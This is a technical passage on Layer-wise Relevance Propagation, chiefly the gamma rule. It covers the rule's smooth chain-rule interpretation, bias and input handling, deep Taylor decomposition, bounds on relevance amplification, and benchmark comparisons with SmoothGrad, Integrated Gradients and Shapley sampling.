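Any noise in the gradient passes directly into an LRP-0 map. The large shares add no further noise, because the small relevance of a barely active neuron exactly offsets them. The example neuron has an activation of 0.1, so its relevance is $0.1\,c_k$. Shares of 10 and −9 turn this into $c_k$ and $-0.9\,c_k$. Backpropagation gives the same values once its gradients are multiplied by the activations.

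The map is unstable because these amounts stay large right up to the neuron's threshold. If the second activation rises from 1 to 1.11, the neuron's own activation falls almost to zero, but LRP-0 still sends back about $c_k$ and $-c_k$. At 1.12 the neuron is off and sends back nothing.

### A chain rule with gradual switches

The same substitution in LRP-gamma gives an equation that Samek and colleagues interpret as a smooth variant of the chain rule:

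$$c_j = \sum_k (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)\, \frac{a_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, c_k$$

The fraction no longer cancels to 1. With $P_k$ again the sum of the positive contributions, the denominator for an active neuron is $a_k + \gamma P_k$, and the fraction becomes

$$g_k = \frac{a_k}{a_k + \gamma P_k}$$

This replaces the ReLU's switch between 0 and 1. It falls gradually to zero as the neuron approaches its threshold, so there is no jump when the neuron turns off. In the following table, the second activation of the example neuron increases while the first stays at 1. The last two columns show the weights by which each method multiplies $c_k$ when propagating it to the two inputs.

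| Second activation | Neuron's activation | Ordinary chain rule | LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, −0.9 | 1, −0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1, −0.9 | 0.86, −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1, −0.9 | 0.36, −0.26 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 1, −0.9 | 0.05, −0.03 |
| 1.12 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first row shows that an active neuron with no negative contributions passes relevance to its active inputs just as backpropagation would, because the switch value of $1/(1+\gamma)$ cancels the extra weight. When there are negative contributions, the rule shrinks both positive and negative weights, but it always shrinks the negative ones by a further factor of $1 + \gamma$. This biases the rule towards positive weights, even though none ends up larger than in the ordinary chain rule.

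Samek and colleagues compare this smoothing to SmoothGrad, but note that LRP builds it into the network's layers and so needs only one backward pass. The analogy is loose because SmoothGrad still estimates the gradient of a function, while the factors in LRP-gamma are generally not the gradient of any function. In the example neuron, differentiating each of the two weights with respect to the other activation gives different results, whereas the corresponding second derivatives of a smooth function would be equal.

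The choice of layers that use a rule also affects how far a map departs from gradient × input. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations often used to study chaos. Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP-gamma and 0.68 with the z+ rule. They used these two rules only in the penultimate layer and LRP-epsilon elsewhere, so the 0.95 correlation may not hold when all layers use LRP-gamma. They also warn that favouring positive contributions can distort explanations of weather and climate models, where the balance between opposing effects is often what matters.

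### The maximum of two numbers

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how this affects a complete map. For non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues build it from three hidden neurons. Leaving out a final ReLU that has no effect, their network is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

At (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01. The third neuron accounts for 1.005 of this and divides it almost equally between the inputs, as 0.505 and 0.5. The first neuron accounts for only 0.005, but the inputs contribute 1.01 and −1.00 to it, which nearly cancel. LRP-0 therefore multiplies the 0.005 by 101 and −100, giving the inputs 0.505 and −0.5. Adding these to the third neuron's scores gives (1.01, 0), so the first neuron has moved about half of the relevance from the second input to the first, although it accounts for only about 0.5% of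 the output.

At (1.00, 1.01), the second neuron does the same in the opposite direction. LRP-gamma nearly removes the effect. Montavon and colleagues also found that the z+ rule gives a smooth transition for this function.

| Rule | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.529, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.529) |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.515, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.515) |
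| z+ | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

As $\gamma$ increases, the scores also approach the Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. If a missing feature counts as zero, the Shapley values at (1.01, 1.00) are exactly (0.51, 0.50). Letzgus and colleagues report the same tendency in practice, particularly when the lower layers use a larger $\gamma$.

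However, the good result depends on how the network computes the function. For non-negative inputs, the maximum is also

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$$

This network has the same output and gradient, so LRP-0 still gives (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1.00). But LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives (0.048, 0.962), and the z+ rule gives (0.01, 1.00). Both rules assign almost all the relevance to the smaller input because most of the output comes through a neuron whose only input is $x_2$. Both maps are still stable, since they barely change at (1.00, 1.01), but the z+ scores are as far from the Shapley values as those of gradient × input. LRP-gamma scores depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same function can get very different maps.

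### One backward pass with altered weights

A program can apply LRP-gamma to a layer with the help of a copy whose weights are $w + \gamma w^+$. The review by Samek and colleagues describes four steps:

1. Run the copy on the stored activations to get the denominators $z_k$, and add a small $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero.
2. Divide the relevance of each upper neuron by its denominator, $s_k = R_k / z_k$.
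3. Send the results back through the copy, $c_j = \sum_k (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)\, s_k$.
4. Multiply by the activations, $R_j = a_j c_j$.

Step 3 is the same operation as backpropagation through the copied layer, so existing software can do it, including for convolutions. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon.

Looping over the layers in this way is awkward for networks with skip connections. The review's alternative is to change each layer so that its output stays the same but its derivative follows the modified chain rule. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, this takes a few lines:

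```python
def gamma_layer(layer, altered, a, eps=1e-6):
    out = layer(a)            # ordinary weighted sum
    z = altered(a) + eps      # same layer with weights w + gamma * max(0, w)
    return z * (out / z).detach()
```

The returned value is `out`, because `z` cancels. The `detach` command makes the software treat the ratio `out / z` as a constant during backpropagation, so the derivative is that of the altered layer times the ratio. After the ReLU, this is exactly the gradual switch $g_k$. Once every linear and convolutional layer has this form, one ordinary backward pass gives the factors, and multiplying them by the input gives the map:

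```python
x.requires_grad_()
model(x)[0, target].backward()
relevance = x * x.grad
```

An LRP explanation takes about three times as long as a forward pass. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second for LRP, 5.8 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients that used 25 gradient evaluations, and 2.4 for covering up parts of the image one at a time. However, LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer, while Integrated Gradients needs only the gradient.

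Pooling layers have no trained weights, but average-pooling is equivalent to a linear layer with equal positive weights, so any of the rules can handle it. For max-pooling, many implementations give all the relevance to the largest value in the window, which brings back the jumps seen in the gradient. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations. A window with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 then gets shares of 0.28, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22, which change only slightly if one of the 0.8s overtakes the 0.9. Practitioners usually merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear layer before computing the map. Attention and other kinds of normalisation need their own rules.

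### Biases

A propagation rule can either treat a bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1, which takes its own share of the relevance, or leave it out of the denominator, so that the input neurons receive all the relevance.

Suppose the example neuron also has a bias of 0.4, which raises its activation from 0.1 to 0.5:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias counted | 2 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
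| LRP-0, bias left out | 10 | −9 | none |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 0.25), bias counted | 1.47 | −1.06 | 0.59 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 0.25), bias left out | 3.57 | −2.57 | none |

Counting the bias gives more moderate shares here, but the inputs then receive only 20% of the relevance under LRP-0 and 41% under LRP-gamma. The rest stays with the bias and never reaches the heatmap. Leaving the bias out conserves the relevance, but the shares are then as large as if the neuron were close to its threshold, which it is not. Counting a negative bias makes the denominator smaller and the shares larger.

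With biases, LRP-0 still equals gradient × input if the rule includes them in the denominator, because the denominator then still equals $a_k$. However, it does not conserve relevance in this case, and neither does gradient × input. If the rule leaves the biases out, LRP-0 conserves relevance but no longer equals gradient × input.

Montavon and colleagues leave out the bias in their implementation of the z+ rule and recommend training networks with biases that are zero or negative. The training advice does not help with a network that is already trained, so anyone comparing LRP results should check how each implementation treats biases.

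### Negative inputs and pixels

LRP-gamma emphasises positive weights, which is the same as favouring positive contributions only if the activations are non-negative. Activations are non-negative after a ReLU, but the first layer often receives pixel values that include negatives because of preprocessing.

The failure can be severe enough to give both of a neuron's inputs shares with the wrong sign. With inputs (−1, −1) and weights (0.9, −1), the contributions are −0.9 and 1, so the neuron is active at 0.1 because of the second input. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the rule increases the positive weight to 1.125, which changes the first contribution to −1.125. The denominator is then −0.125, and the shares are 9 for the first input and −8 for the second.

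A straightforward repair is to strengthen the contributions instead of the weights:

$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0,\, a_j w_{jk})$$

For non-negative activations, this is the ordinary gamma rule. In the example, it gives −2.57 and 3.57. If the neuron's output can be negative, the extra weight should go to the contributions with the same sign as the output.

Pixels have a known range, which allows another solution. If pixel $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $h_i$, the bounded-input rule divides the relevance of neuron $j$ among the pixels in proportion to

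$$z_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

For a positive weight, only the first term remains, so the pixel gets credit for being brighter than its minimum. If the weight is negative, only the second term remains, and the pixel gets credit for being darker than its maximum. Neither term can be negative, so the contributions cannot cancel. With pixel values (0.8, 0.3) on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights (1, −0.9), LRP-0 gives shares of 1.51 and −0.51, while the bounded-input rule gives 0.56 and 0.44. The second pixel changes from evidence against the neuron's activation to evidence for it, because a brighter pixel would have lowered the activation further.

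This rule also avoids the problem that Kindermans and colleagues found when they added a constant to all inputs and adjusted the biases. The formula contains only the differences between each pixel and its limits, so the map stays the same as long as the limits shift by the same constant.

For inputs without known limits, Montavon and colleagues list a rule that divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2$, regardless of the input values.

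### Dividing by the number of inputs instead

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also blame the poor results of LRP-0 on small denominators, but their solution does not favour positive contributions. They replace the sum in the denominator with $M_k$, the number of inputs to neuron $k$:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{M_k}\, R_k$$

Here $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ receives from neuron $k$. A scaling step then accounts for the number of neurons in the layer. In the one-neuron example, the shares before this step are 0.5 and −0.45. These shares cannot become very large through cancellation, and the method has no parameter to tune.

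The drawback is that the rule does not conserve relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a multiplicative factor, but that factor varies within a layer. The shares of the example neuron sum to 0.05, and the sum would be different for a neuron with a different activation. In effect, the rule multiplies each path through the network by the activations of all the neurons along it, so strongly active neurons pass on more than their share of relevance and barely active ones pass on little. Only the relative sizes of the final scores are meaningful.

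Small denominators also occur in residual networks. When Nyiri and Gibaru simply added the relevance from a skip connection to that from the layers it bypasses, the maps had visible artefacts. To prevent this, they rescale both parts by dividing by their sums, which can be close to zero.

The method was tested on handwritten digits with a noisy grey background. The test measured the network's accuracy after all but the highest-scoring pixels were set to black. All the LRP variants, including LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$, quickly passed 95%, so the test hardly separates them. The claim that the new method concentrates better on the digit rests mainly on example images.

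### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first propagation rules were largely heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to give them a theoretical basis. They start from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ by a linear one. If the output at the reference point is zero, then

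$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term can serve as the score of one feature. Such a reference point is called a root point. For a network that detects buildings, a good one might be the same photograph with the building blurred out.

Such a point is hard to find for an entire deep network, because the search takes a lot of computation and may end at an image that looks the same as the original but has a very different output. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore performs a separate expansion for every neuron. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$, so the relevance is as simple a function of the layer below as the activation is. Each expansion then only needs activations $\tilde{a}$ in the layer below at which that neuron reaches zero.

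The choice of root point determines the rule. For LRP-gamma, the search starts at the actual activations and reduces all of them, but reduces those with positive weights faster by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\, a_j \quad (w_{jk} \le 0), \qquad \tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\,(1+\gamma)\, a_j \quad (w_{jk} > 0)$$

The Taylor term for neuron $j$ is $(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k = t\, a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)\, c_k$. The terms must sum to $R_k$, which fixes $t$ and gives exactly the gamma rule. For the example neuron, with activations (1, 1), the root points are:

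| γ | Root point | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | (0.64, 0.71) | 0.46 |
| 1 | (0.82, 0.91) | 0.20 |
| Limit (z+) | (0.90, 1) | 0.10 |

In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues use these distances to explain the gain in stability. The root point of LRP-0 is at the origin, far from the data, so it brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. A nearby root point compares the activations with a similar case in which the neuron would have been inactive.

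The assumption that $c_k$ is constant is the weak point, because $c_k$ depends on the activations through both the forward pass and the relevance computed in higher layers. The chapter argues that two nested sums weaken this dependence enough to ignore it, which is plausible but not proven.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined what happens without this shortcut. They first show that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient may be quite different in another region and the error of the expansion then has no bound. If the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the method reduces to something very close to gradient × input. If they move with the activations, the theory can justify any explanation. This is because computing one layer's relevance involves differentiating the relevance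 of the layer above, which includes the derivative of its root point, and that derivative can take any value depending on how the root points are chosen to move.

This is a serious problem for the theory because its other requirements exclude so little. Montavon and colleagues (2015) require the scores to be non-negative and to sum to the output. They note that a map with the same score everywhere meets both conditions, as does one that assigns the whole output to the first pixel. The root points were supposed to narrow the choice. Shapley values avoid this problem because a short list of axioms determines them uniquely.

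The practical version of the method, which holds $c_k$ constant, does not check whether its root points lie in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf tested a small network and found that they did not for a substantial number of inputs. Choosing a root point closer to the input therefore does not guarantee a valid Taylor expansion. In a network without biases, shrinking the whole input towards zero never leaves the linear region. LRP-0 therefore satisfies the condition and has the soundest Taylor justification, even though its root point is the farthest away and its explanations are the noisiest.

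Sixt and Landgraf dispute the claim that the rules follow from a Taylor expansion of the network. Their objection does not affect the formula of LRP-gamma or the way its switches close gradually near a threshold, since both follow from simple algebra. But it removes a common argument for trusting the maps, so the case for the rule has to rest on measurements of stability and faithfulness.

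## How much stability the gamma rule adds

For a neuron with contributions of 1 and −0.9, LRP-0 turns each unit of relevance into 19 units in total absolute value. LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ reduces this to 6.14. Maeß and colleagues extend this calculation from one neuron to a whole network and measure the effect on real images.

### A matrix of all the explanations

For a single image, Maeß and colleagues compute a map for every output of the network and divide each map by the sum of its scores. The results are the columns of the redistribution matrix $R$, which has one row per input feature. Each column sums to 1 and shows how one output is shared out among the features. Multiplying the matrix by a list $y$ of output values gives the explanation:

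$$\mathcal{E}(y) = R\,y$$

If the explanation is for "boat", $y$ contains the boat output and zeros for all other classes. If it is for why the network scores "boat" above "car", $y$ also contains the car output with a minus sign.

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them limits how much any explanation can grow:

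$$\frac{\|\mathcal{E}(y)\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \le \sigma_1$$

The paper measures stability by $1/\sigma_1$ and class sensitivity by the overall size of the singular values, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$. The second measure includes the singular values after the first because, if those are all zero, the maps for different classes are multiples of each other. The stability-sensitivity metric (SSM) is the product of the two measures. The following examples have two classes and two features.

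| Map for class A | Map for class B | σ₁ | σ₂ | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, −4) | (5, −4) | 9.06 | 0 | 0.11 | 9.06 | 1 |
| (5, −4) | (−4, 5) | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.06 | 1.01 |

The third row shows a weakness of the sensitivity measure. The maps for the two classes are identical, yet the measure is nine times as high as in the second row because it includes $\sigma_1$, which rises with noise. A high value at small $\gamma$ may therefore partly reflect large scores that cancel. The SSM corrects for this. It is 1 whenever all maps are multiples of each other. If there are at least as many features as classes, its maximum is the square root of the number of outputs, or about 32 for 1,000 classes.

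### A limit on amplification in each layer

For LRP, $R$ is a product of smaller matrices, one per layer, whose columns contain the shares that each neuron passes down. Let $r_k$ be the size of neuron $k$'s negative contributions divided by the sum of its positive ones. The gamma rule multiplies the positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ and divides everything by the new total, so the absolute shares add up to

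$$\frac{1+\gamma+r_k}{1+\gamma-r_k} = 1 + \frac{2r_k}{1+\gamma-r_k}$$

For the example neuron, $r_k = 0.9$, and the formula gives the 19 and 6.14 from above. In the worst case, all of a layer's relevance enters through the active neuron with the highest ratio, $c$. The layer can therefore multiply the total absolute relevance by at most $1 + 2c/(1-c+\gamma)$. If $B_l$ is this limit for layer $l$, then after $L$ layers the absolute scores in the map add up to at most $B_1 B_2 \cdots B_L$ times the sum of the absolute values in $y$.

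| γ | One layer, c = 0.5 | Ten layers, c = 0.5 | One layer, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59,000 | 199 |
| 0.04 | 2.85 | 36,000 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4,800 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 165 | 3.0 |
| Limit (z+) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column suggests why even a small $\gamma$ can make a visible difference. A $\gamma$ of 0.04 hardly changes the limit for a layer at $c = 0.5$, but cuts it by a factor of five at $c = 0.99$. Since $c$ is the highest ratio in the layer, one barely active neuron is enough to bring it close to 1, and a layer with thousands of neurons will usually have several such neurons.

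The limit can be far above the actual amplification, especially at $\gamma = 0$. A barely active neuron has enormous shares under LRP-0, but it also receives very little relevance, and the formula does not account for this. The fall from 59,000 to 165 is therefore in the worst case, and the maps themselves will improve by less. The limit also does not apply directly to the stability measured in the experiments, because the formula adds up absolute values, whereas $\sigma_1$ uses Euclidean length.

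The derivation also assumes that an active neuron's positive contributions outweigh its negative ones. A positive bias can break this assumption. For example, a neuron with contributions of 1 and −1.25 and a bias of 0.5 has an activation of 0.25. If the rule leaves out the bias and uses $\gamma = 0.25$, the denominator is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0, so the gamma rule causes a division by zero. Counting the bias as a contribution avoids this.

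The limit describes the amplification for one input. It does not guarantee that the map stays the same when the input changes, because every entry of $R$ depends on the activations. The z+ rule has the lowest possible limit, 1 in every layer, but attackers could still make it produce maps of their choice.

### Stability and pixel-flipping on two networks

Maeß and colleagues tested the gamma rule on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 handwritten digits. For the photographs, they used VGG-16, with LRP-gamma in the first three of its five convolutional blocks and the bounded-input rule for the pixels. For the digits, they used a small classifier that they had made unusually deep so that it would be hard to explain, with LRP-gamma in every layer except the last.

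In both networks, a larger $\gamma$ raised stability and lowered sensitivity. Example heatmaps were noisy at $\gamma = 0.005$. At 0.04 they had little noise and still differed between classes, and at 0.3 they were smooth but did not distinguish the classes well. The SSM peaked at 0.04 for both networks.

The researchers also ran pixel-flipping on the 5% of features with the highest scores, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The comparison on digits included Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random feature orders. The numbers below are medians for each method's best setting.

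| Test | LRP-gamma | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, SSM (higher is better) | 1.24 (γ = 0.04) | 1.31 | 1.26 | not run |
| ImageNet, pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 4.81 (γ = 0.3) | 4.81 | 5.03 | not run |
| Digits, SSM (higher is better) | 1.18 (γ = 0.04) | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Digits, pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 3.53 (γ = 0.07) | 5.10 | 4.58 | 3.49 |

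On digits, LRP-gamma was much more faithful than SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and almost as faithful as Shapley sampling, which is far slower. On ImageNet, it only tied with SmoothGrad. The comparison slightly favours LRP, because the researchers picked the best of 11 values of $\gamma$ on ImageNet and the best of 80 on digits, using the same images they used for the reported results. They tried four noise levels for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, and a single setting for Integrated Gradients, with only 10 points along its path.

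LRP-gamma came last on ImageNet by the SSM, but the differences are hard to interpret because all three scores are close to the minimum of 1. A score of 1.24 means that a single direction accounts for 65% of the total squared amplification. Dividing each map by its sum may partly explain these low scores. Among 1,000 classes, some will have an output close to zero, and dividing by it produces a huge column. The largest singular value would then mostly describe a class that no user would want explained.

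The best $\gamma$ also depends on the test. On ImageNet, 0.3 did best in pixel-flipping, but Maeß and colleagues describe sensitivity as low at that value. This is possible because a map that highlights the main object for every class can still do well in pixel-flipping, as can a map of the image's centre.

Entropy, which is high when a map spreads its scores evenly over many pixels, was also best at $\gamma = 0.3$ on ImageNet, but at 0.1 on digits. Researchers use entropy to detect noise, but it can miss noise concentrated in a few pixels. SmoothGrad had its best entropy at the lowest noise level, where its maps were clearly unstable. The experiments support using some $\gamma$ above zero but do not show which value is best.

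The singular value decomposition also splits a heatmap into a sum of parts, one for each singular value. For a photograph of a paddle, raising $\gamma$ from 0.04 to 0.11 moved most of the heatmap into the parts for the few largest singular values. These parts were less noisy, but when fewer parts contribute, the heatmaps for different outputs have fewer ways to differ.

### Speed, file size and a weaker result on ResNet-50

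Samek and colleagues measured a speed advantage for LRP on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They also compared the same methods by the file size of their heatmaps and by pixel-flipping. The LRP heatmaps came from a composite of rules that includes the gamma rule, and the occlusion method covered patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

| Measure | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
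|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 189 |
| Heatmap file size, VGG-16 (bytes) | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| Heatmap file size, ResNet-50 (bytes) | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |

File size is a proxy for readability here, because images with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels compress into larger files. By this measure, LRP maps contain much less fine detail than Integrated Gradients maps but more than occlusion maps. A blank heatmap would have the smallest file, so file size is only useful alongside a faithfulness test.

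In the pixel-flipping test, removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients lowered the network's output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. With 10% of the pixels removed from a photograph of a dog, the network had lost most of its confidence, although the picture looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had ranked highest the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, so removing them in effect produced an adversarial example. The rankings from LRP and occlusion lowered the output more steadily, until no evidence for the class was left. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on whether one cares about the first few pixels or the whole object.

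LRP's explanations were more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, where their files were also 60% larger. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference in faithfulness to how the networks shrink the image: VGG-16 uses pooling layers, whereas ResNet-50 uses strided convolutions. This fits the grid patterns that strided convolutions cause in gradients, but the two networks also differ in depth, skip connections and batch normalisation.

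### Choosing rules for different layers

The VGG-16 experiment used LRP-gamma in only some layers. Most practical applications of LRP also use composites, which apply different rules to different layers, partly because a rule that strongly favours positive contributions tends to highlight every object in the image when used in every layer.

Researchers had judged composites mostly by eye until 2019, when Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues measured what share of a map's positive relevance falls inside a box around the labelled object (*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*). They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs with the shallower CaffeNet. The table shows the average share for objects that cover at most a quarter of the image.

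| Rules | CaffeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha-beta with α = 2 in convolutions | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Composite, z+ in convolutions | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| z+ in all layers | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Same score for every pixel | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Both composites in the table also divide relevance equally among the inputs in the first layer. They beat the uniform rules on both networks. Among the uniform rules, LRP-0 did worse than the z+ rule on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to shattered gradients in the deeper network. But z+ did worse than LRP-0 on CaffeNet, probably because Pascal VOC photographs often show several kinds of object and z+ highlights them all.

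The test assumes that the networks base their decisions on the object. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the output more. The results are good evidence for composites but only indirect evidence for LRP-gamma, which the researchers did not test.

Batch normalisation is another practical problem. During prediction it subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ from the output of a linear layer, multiplies the result by a number $s$ and adds a constant $t$. Together, the two steps are a single linear layer with the parameters

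$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + t$$

Merging them leaves the predictions unchanged but can change an LRP map considerably. For example, if $s$ is −1, a neuron with weights (1, −0.9) has effective weights (−1, 0.9). Without merging, the gamma rule would favour the first input, even though that input lowers the neuron's activation.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect of merging on networks trained on ImageNet. Merging is difficult in some architectures, such as DenseNet, which feeds the output of each layer to many later ones. DenseNet has a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution, so they first had to swap the normalisation and the ReLU by giving the ReLU a different threshold. The results below are for a composite that uses LRP-epsilon in the fully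 connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutions. Faithfulness is the area over the pixel-flipping curve, so higher is better. Input sensitivity is the average change in the map under small random changes to the image, so lower is better.

| Network | Faithfulness, separate | Faithfulness, merged | Input sensitivity, separate | Input sensitivity, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
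| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Merging made a large difference on DenseNet-121, where it improved both measures. On the other networks, faithfulness rose slightly or stayed the same, but the maps became a little more sensitive to input changes. With the alpha-beta rule instead of the z+ rule, merging lowered faithfulness on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20.

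The same paper has the most direct evidence on where to use a large $\gamma$. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of VGG-13 into four groups (the lowest, middle and highest convolutions and the fully connected layers) and tried $\gamma$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 in each. They tested every combination with and without merged batch normalisation, which made 2,592 configurations.

Input sensitivity depended almost entirely on $\gamma$ in the first three convolutional layers, while how much the map changed with the class depended mostly on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers. High values in the lowest layers made the maps less noisy and seemed to improve faithfulness, localisation and conciseness. This supports the usual advice to use a strong rule near the pixels and a weak one near the output, which should reduce noise in the lower layers without losing much class information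 in the upper ones.

Beyond that, each measure favoured a different combination. The search included no $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.1, so it could not test 0.04, where the SSM peaked on VGG-16. Anyone who tunes $\gamma$ has to decide first what the map is for, and should use different images for tuning and for reporting the result.

### Graph networks with known signals

Tests on photographs can only estimate which features a network uses. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial graphs with a planted signal. Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes, and the label depended on a single node, a central node and its neighbours (a hub), a connected group of five nodes (a pathway) or a chain of five nodes with increasing weights (a cascade). The table shows the share of absolute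 relevance that each rule assigned to the signal nodes in a network with three graph layers.

| Signal | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma | Alpha-beta | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

LRP-gamma scored slightly higher than LRP-epsilon on all four signals. The small gain is unsurprising, because amplification can build up only a little over the network's three graph layers. The paper does not give its value of $\gamma$. On the single-node signal, the network was right only 80% of the time, so the low scores there may be partly due to the network not having fully learned the signal.

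The z+ rule did poorly on pathways and cascades, where scoring every node equally would already give the five signal nodes a share of 0.42. One likely reason is that the rule, as Higgins and colleagues implemented it, ignores negative inputs, and the signal was strongly negative in about half of the graphs. The result is a reason to avoid the rule on data with negative features, but it provides little evidence about image networks, whose activations after a ReLU are never negative.

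### Averaging LRP maps

Averaging over noisy inputs works for LRP as it does for gradients. *SmoothLRP*, by Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, averaged the maps for 50 noisy copies of each image on VGG-16. This slightly improved the maps from LRP-0, LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and a composite, mainly by reducing background noise. In a survey with only six participants, people tended to prefer the original LRP map when it showed many details and edges, which averaging often removes.

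How many copies an average needs depends on how widely the scores can vary. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the average score of one feature is within $t$ of its true mean with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of copies is at least

$$m = \frac{(\text{range})^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) derives this range for several rules, assuming a total relevance of 1. For gradients, the bound is the product of the sizes of the weights in all layers. For the z+ rule, the range is 1 however large the weights are, because all shares are positive and sum to 1.

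For LRP-gamma, they require $\sqrt{\gamma}$ to be larger than both 1 and the ratio of negative to positive contributions in every neuron. With ten layers and $\gamma = 100$, their formula gives a range of about 1,600. This is far from tight, since multiplying the layer limits that Maeß and colleagues derived gives a range of about 7 under the same condition.

Even a range of 1 has little practical use for single pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, the average pixel's share of the relevance is about 0.00002. Guaranteeing an error no larger than that share with 95% probability would take more than four billion copies.

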